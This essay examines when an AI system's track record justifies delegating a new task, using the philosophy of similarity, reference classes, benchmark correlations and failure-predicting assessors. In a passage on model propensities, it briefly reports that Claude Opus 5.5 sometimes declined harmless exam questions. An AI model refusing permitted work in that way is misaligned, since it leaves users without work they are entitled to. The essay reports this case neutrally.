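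Mineault and colleagues make a more specific proposal, to train models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. A test should compare this method with an equal amount of ordinary training on the same tasks. If both worked equally well, the models would have needed more practice at those tasks, not records of the thinking behind them.

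## When past success supports trust in a new task

Until researchers can explain why models fail where they do, users have to rely mainly on a system's track record. Their reasoning has this form:

1. The system has succeeded at certain tasks.
2. The new task is like them.
3. So the system will probably succeed at the new task.

The conclusion follows only if "like" refers to model task similarity, meaning that this system's success at the old tasks goes with success at the new one. Experiments on people's inferences found that they usually rely on human task similarity instead. Someone who has watched GPT-4 name Tom Cruise's mother will see naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son as a similar task. The second premise is then true only in the sense of human task similarity, so the conclusion does not follow.

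A record of successes is also weak evidence if someone picked the tasks to show the system at its best. Even a fair record doesn't show which tasks are alike for the system. Three older problems in philosophy help explain why this is hard to find out.

### Alike in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of an essay he published around 1970, that similarity can't justify predictions. He is certain that the future will be like the past in some way, because everything is like everything else in some way. But a prediction depends on how the future will be like the past, which he doesn't know.

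His example is a graph of two properties of a material, such as pressure and volume, where all the measurements so far lie on a straight line. A new point on the same line would resemble the earlier ones. But so would a point far from the line, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points.

Counting shared properties doesn't show how alike two things are. Goodman treats every possible group of things as a property that its members share. In a universe of three things, A and B share two groups, the pair AB and the trio ABC. Each of the other pairs also shares two groups. With n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other. Some properties have to count for more, and which ones depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may sort suitcases by color and shape, but the pilot cares about their weight and the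 owner about their destination.

Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system with a task needs to know which properties of the task affect whether the system succeeds, and these may be ones a person would never consider. For example, GPT-4's success at decoding a cipher depended partly on how common the decoded sentence was, which makes no difference to a person who follows the cipher's rule.

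Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once we name how two things are alike. If we call two suitcases alike in being heavy, we are only saying that both are heavy. In the second premise, we should therefore name a property that the old and new tasks share, and in the first, we should state how often the system succeeds at tasks with that property.

### One record, several success rates

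Every task has many properties, and the success rate may be different for each. Suppose a property company has used a model to find the payment date in 400 documents, half of them leases and half loan agreements. The next document is a scanned lease. The company's invented record supports four different forecasts:

| Group | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 360 of 400 | 90% |
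| Leases | 188 of 200 | 94% |
| Scanned documents | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Scanned leases | 6 of 10 | 60% |

If delegation is worthwhile only when the success rate is above 90%, as it was for the warehouse manager, then the record on leases justifies delegating but the record on scanned documents does not. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to change with the class we choose.

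Hans Reichenbach, who understood probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class is scanned leases, but ten results are too few to be reliable, since they are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. There may also be no single narrowest class. The new document might be a scanned lease that comes from a particular office and also has handwritten notes, and neither of those two groups of leases contains the other.

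Alan Hájek has argued that the leading alternatives to Reichenbach's view face versions of the same problem, and that probability given some condition should be the basic notion. On this view, all four rates can be correct answers to different questions, but the company still has to choose which one to act on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the problem of finding one individual's probability from the problem of making many such predictions at once. They argue that statistics can't solve the individual case, but that scale makes the problem easier. A company with thousands of documents could check whether its forecasts are right on average within overlapping groups, such as leases and scans, but it still couldn't establish the true probability for one particular lease.

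A model's scores can differ widely across tasks that share a label. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored on four benchmarks whose creators present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Someone who knew only that the model had done well at "reasoning" on GSM8K would have had little idea how it would do on the others.

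### Choosing the group before the result

The third problem comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In an influential 1998 critique of the theory, Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's definition, on which a type of process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths across a wide range of situations of the sort we typically meet. But each act of forming a belief belongs to many types. Recognizing a friend across a dark street is an instance of vision, of vision in poor light and of recognizing a familiar face, and these types are not equally reliable. The generality problem is to say which type determines whether the belief is justified.

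Conee and Feldman require any solution to the generality problem to be principled, which rules out choosing a type of process in each case to get the verdict we already favor. People can make the same mistake with AI. After a model reads a scanned lease correctly, an enthusiast can credit its skill with leases, and after it misreads one, blame its known weakness with scans. A company can avoid this by deciding how to group tasks before it sees the result.

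The company's problem is easier in one respect than that of the reliabilist, who has to find the one type that settles whether a belief is justified. The company only needs groups that forecast well, and it can test rival groupings on new documents. Its record suggests that format affects accuracy more than the kind of document does. The model was right on 94% of typed documents and 70% of scanned ones, a much larger gap than between leases (94%) and loan agreements (86%).

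### One ability behind many scores

A serious objection is that users may not need to find the right group, because a model that does well on some tasks tends to do well on others. Psychologists have long observed this in people, and Charles Spearman explained the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests by a single general factor, called g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for a similar factor in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. He notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not just how many abilities someone has.

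Performance on one AI benchmark correlates strongly with performance on others. When the research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings across a set of benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was only slightly lower for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

This is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark of the form

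expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The data determine all three. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this single number predicts models' scores on 39 benchmarks very well. If so, strong results on a few benchmarks are good evidence that a model will do well on another, even if the tasks look nothing alike. The claim that the system is good at most things could then replace Premise 2.

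Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Someone choosing between two current models can't assume the gap in ability is that wide.

Epoch AI also used principal component analysis to look for what the general factor leaves out. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as office work or using a computer, but relatively weak at vision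 and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

The post describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves every task. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. (The analysis dates from late 2025, a year before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics didn't last.)

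In a deep world, success on familiar tasks would be good evidence about a task that no developer had thought to train for, but in a contingent world it would be good evidence only about the kinds of work developers had already paid to improve.

### What an average leaves out

Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks wouldn't show which questions a particular model will fail. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on one benchmark and the same on another, so the correlation across models is 1. If the 90% model's errors are scattered at random, its chance of solving any question on the second benchmark is 90%, whichever questions it solved on the first.

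A model's average accuracy is sometimes enough to decide whether to delegate. If delegation is worthwhile whenever accuracy is above 80%, a user can delegate the whole second benchmark to this model without checking which questions are similar. The objection therefore holds when the average for the relevant kind of work is safely above the threshold, but it doesn't help a user who has to separate the tasks the model will probably do well from those it probably won't.

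A defender of the general factor could reply that if the same questions are hard for every model, a model's general capability and a question's difficulty together predict whether the model will succeed. Humanity's First Exam offers some support for this, since models from different companies often failed the same prompts. Standardized tests for people use this method, called item response theory. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, it normally estimates a question's difficulty from the results of those who have already tried it, and there are no such results for a new question.

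A single scale of difficulty also can't explain the scores of DeepSeek's model on the four benchmarks. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, yet the model did slightly worse on it because GPQA requires more knowledge of natural and applied science. A model with more knowledge and weaker reasoning could do better on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy. On Humanity's First Exam, even failure on one prompt was only weak evidence of failure on a sibling prompt.

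### Predicting success question by question

A more direct approach is to measure similarity from the model's own results. An assessor is a second program that reads a task and predicts whether a given model will succeed at it, before the model answers. *IntroLM* (2026) states the problem formally. Let x be a prompt, and let ℓ be 1 if the model's answer is good and 0 if it isn't. From a record of pairs (xᵢ, ℓᵢ), the assessor learns a function f(x) that estimates P(ℓ = 1 | x). Training minimizes the average of

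−[ℓ log f(x) + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − f(x))],

which penalizes confident mistakes most. If the model fails, a forecast of 90% costs about 2.3 and a forecast of 60% costs about 0.9.

The property company could build a simple assessor from its 400 results. It could use a logistic regression that multiplies the odds of success by one fixed factor if a document is a lease and by another if it is scanned. This would give the next scanned lease about a 78% chance of success. The forecast uses all 400 documents instead of only ten. It assumes that scanning lowers the odds by the same factor for leases as for loan agreements, which the company could check as more results came in.

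Zhou, who also led the study of easy questions in models up to GPT-4, applies the same idea with his coauthors to much more varied tasks. They rate every question on 18 scales for how much it demands of a test-taker. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, an exercise with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than one with a single sum, but it requires no better arithmetic. They separately record how hard the answer is to guess.

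Written rubrics define levels from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. If someone moves a marble while Sally is away, a question about where she will look for it may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

These ratings help explain why benchmark names are a poor guide to which tasks are similar. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required than in how much logical reasoning they required. A model could do well on them because it knew the subjects, so a high score would be weak evidence that it can reason logically in other tasks.

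The team ran 15 models on all the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. DeepSeek's model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while typical OlymMATH Hard questions require about 4 and sometimes 5. This difference is consistent with the model's scores of 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard.

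To make more precise forecasts, the researchers trained an assessor for each model on the demand levels and the model's past results. They compared these assessors with two others that worked from the question's text. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model. The table gives each assessor's AUC for telling a model's successes from its failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

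| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Average accuracy scores 0.50 because it gives every question the same forecast. On familiar tasks, reading the text worked as well as using the demand levels. The demand levels worked better when the researchers withheld whole tasks or benchmarks from training, which is closer to what a user faces with a new kind of work. On new benchmarks, the summaries of the words did no better than chance.

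Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports that the method's predictions on new tasks are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the method's AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and AUC isn't the share of predictions that are correct. The AUC for GPT-4o was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

The demand scales partly answer all three philosophical problems. They specify the ways tasks can be alike, and they let an assessor combine overlapping groups instead of choosing one. Because the rubrics are the same for every question, nobody can pick a convenient description after seeing the result. People wrote the scales in terms they understand, but how much each scale counts depends on each model's own record.

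The assessors' main weakness is that they always give the same forecast for two questions with the same demand levels. If a model can solve one prompt but not a nearly identical one, the assessor can't predict the difference unless the prompts' ratings differ on at least one scale. Swapping knights and bishops in chess would probably raise the unusualness score, but adding a colon to a prompt probably wouldn't change any rating. The scales also cover only text, while most failures on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures.

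Two papers from February 2026 build on this work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the approach from what a model can do to what it tends to do (its propensities). This matters for trust because a capable model may still decline a task, as Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did with harmless exam questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* relates the scales to human populations. It keeps the fixed definitions of each level, so a question's rating doesn't depend on who takes the test.

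### Fewer failures and more predictable failures

Better models may still need an assessor, because a model can fail less often without its failures becoming easier to predict. A model that never failed would not need one, and the best models already get nearly every prompt in Humanity's First Exam right on a single attempt. In the paper's preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give separate results for each model. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, using the assessor based on demand levels.

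| | Accuracy | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, failures became rarer and more predictable. The reasoning model o1 failed only a little more than half as often as GPT-4o, but its failures on new benchmarks were harder to predict. The assessor's forecasts still roughly matched o1's overall failure rate, but they were worse at identifying which items it would fail.

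This doesn't prove that stronger models fail more erratically. The researchers think the main reason for the result is that they included too few questions hard enough for o1 to get wrong. An assessor can easily separate easy questions from very hard ones, but has much less information to use when the model can answer nearly all of them. They expect that covering a wider range of questions would make forecasts on new benchmarks as accurate as those on familiar ones, but they haven't tested this. All these models are also old now.

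Suppose an older model fails 100 out of 1,000 tasks, and 90 of those failures are in a recognizable group of 200 tasks. A newer model fails only 50, but those failures could be on any of the tasks. As in the warehouse example, doing a task by hand costs $2 and an error costs $20.

| | Done by hand | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, all tasks delegated | 0 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Older model, risky group done by hand | 200 | 10 | $600 |
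| Newer model, all tasks delegated | 0 | 50 | $1,000 |

The older model is cheaper to use because its user knows when not to use it. The newer one would be the better choice if it failed fewer than 30 times. The objection is therefore right that enough improvement outweighs unpredictability, but the amount needed depends on what an error costs. If an error cost $200, a user of the newer model would do best to do every task by hand, for $2,000, because a 5% risk of losing $200 is worse than paying $2. With the older model, doing only the risky group by hand would cost $2,400 in total.

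Rare failures are also harder to learn from. A record of 1,000 results contains about 290 failures if the model is as accurate as GPT-4o was on these questions, but only ten if it is right 99% of the time. Ten failures are too few to show which of many possible properties they share. Even after n successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. It takes about 30 successes in a row to support a success rate above 90%, about 300 to support 99% and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. These successes must all come from the same group of tasks as the new one, so the user still has to decide which tasks belong together.

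Users may also give better models harder work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At that rate, knowing which tasks will succeed helps users far more than knowing the average success rate.
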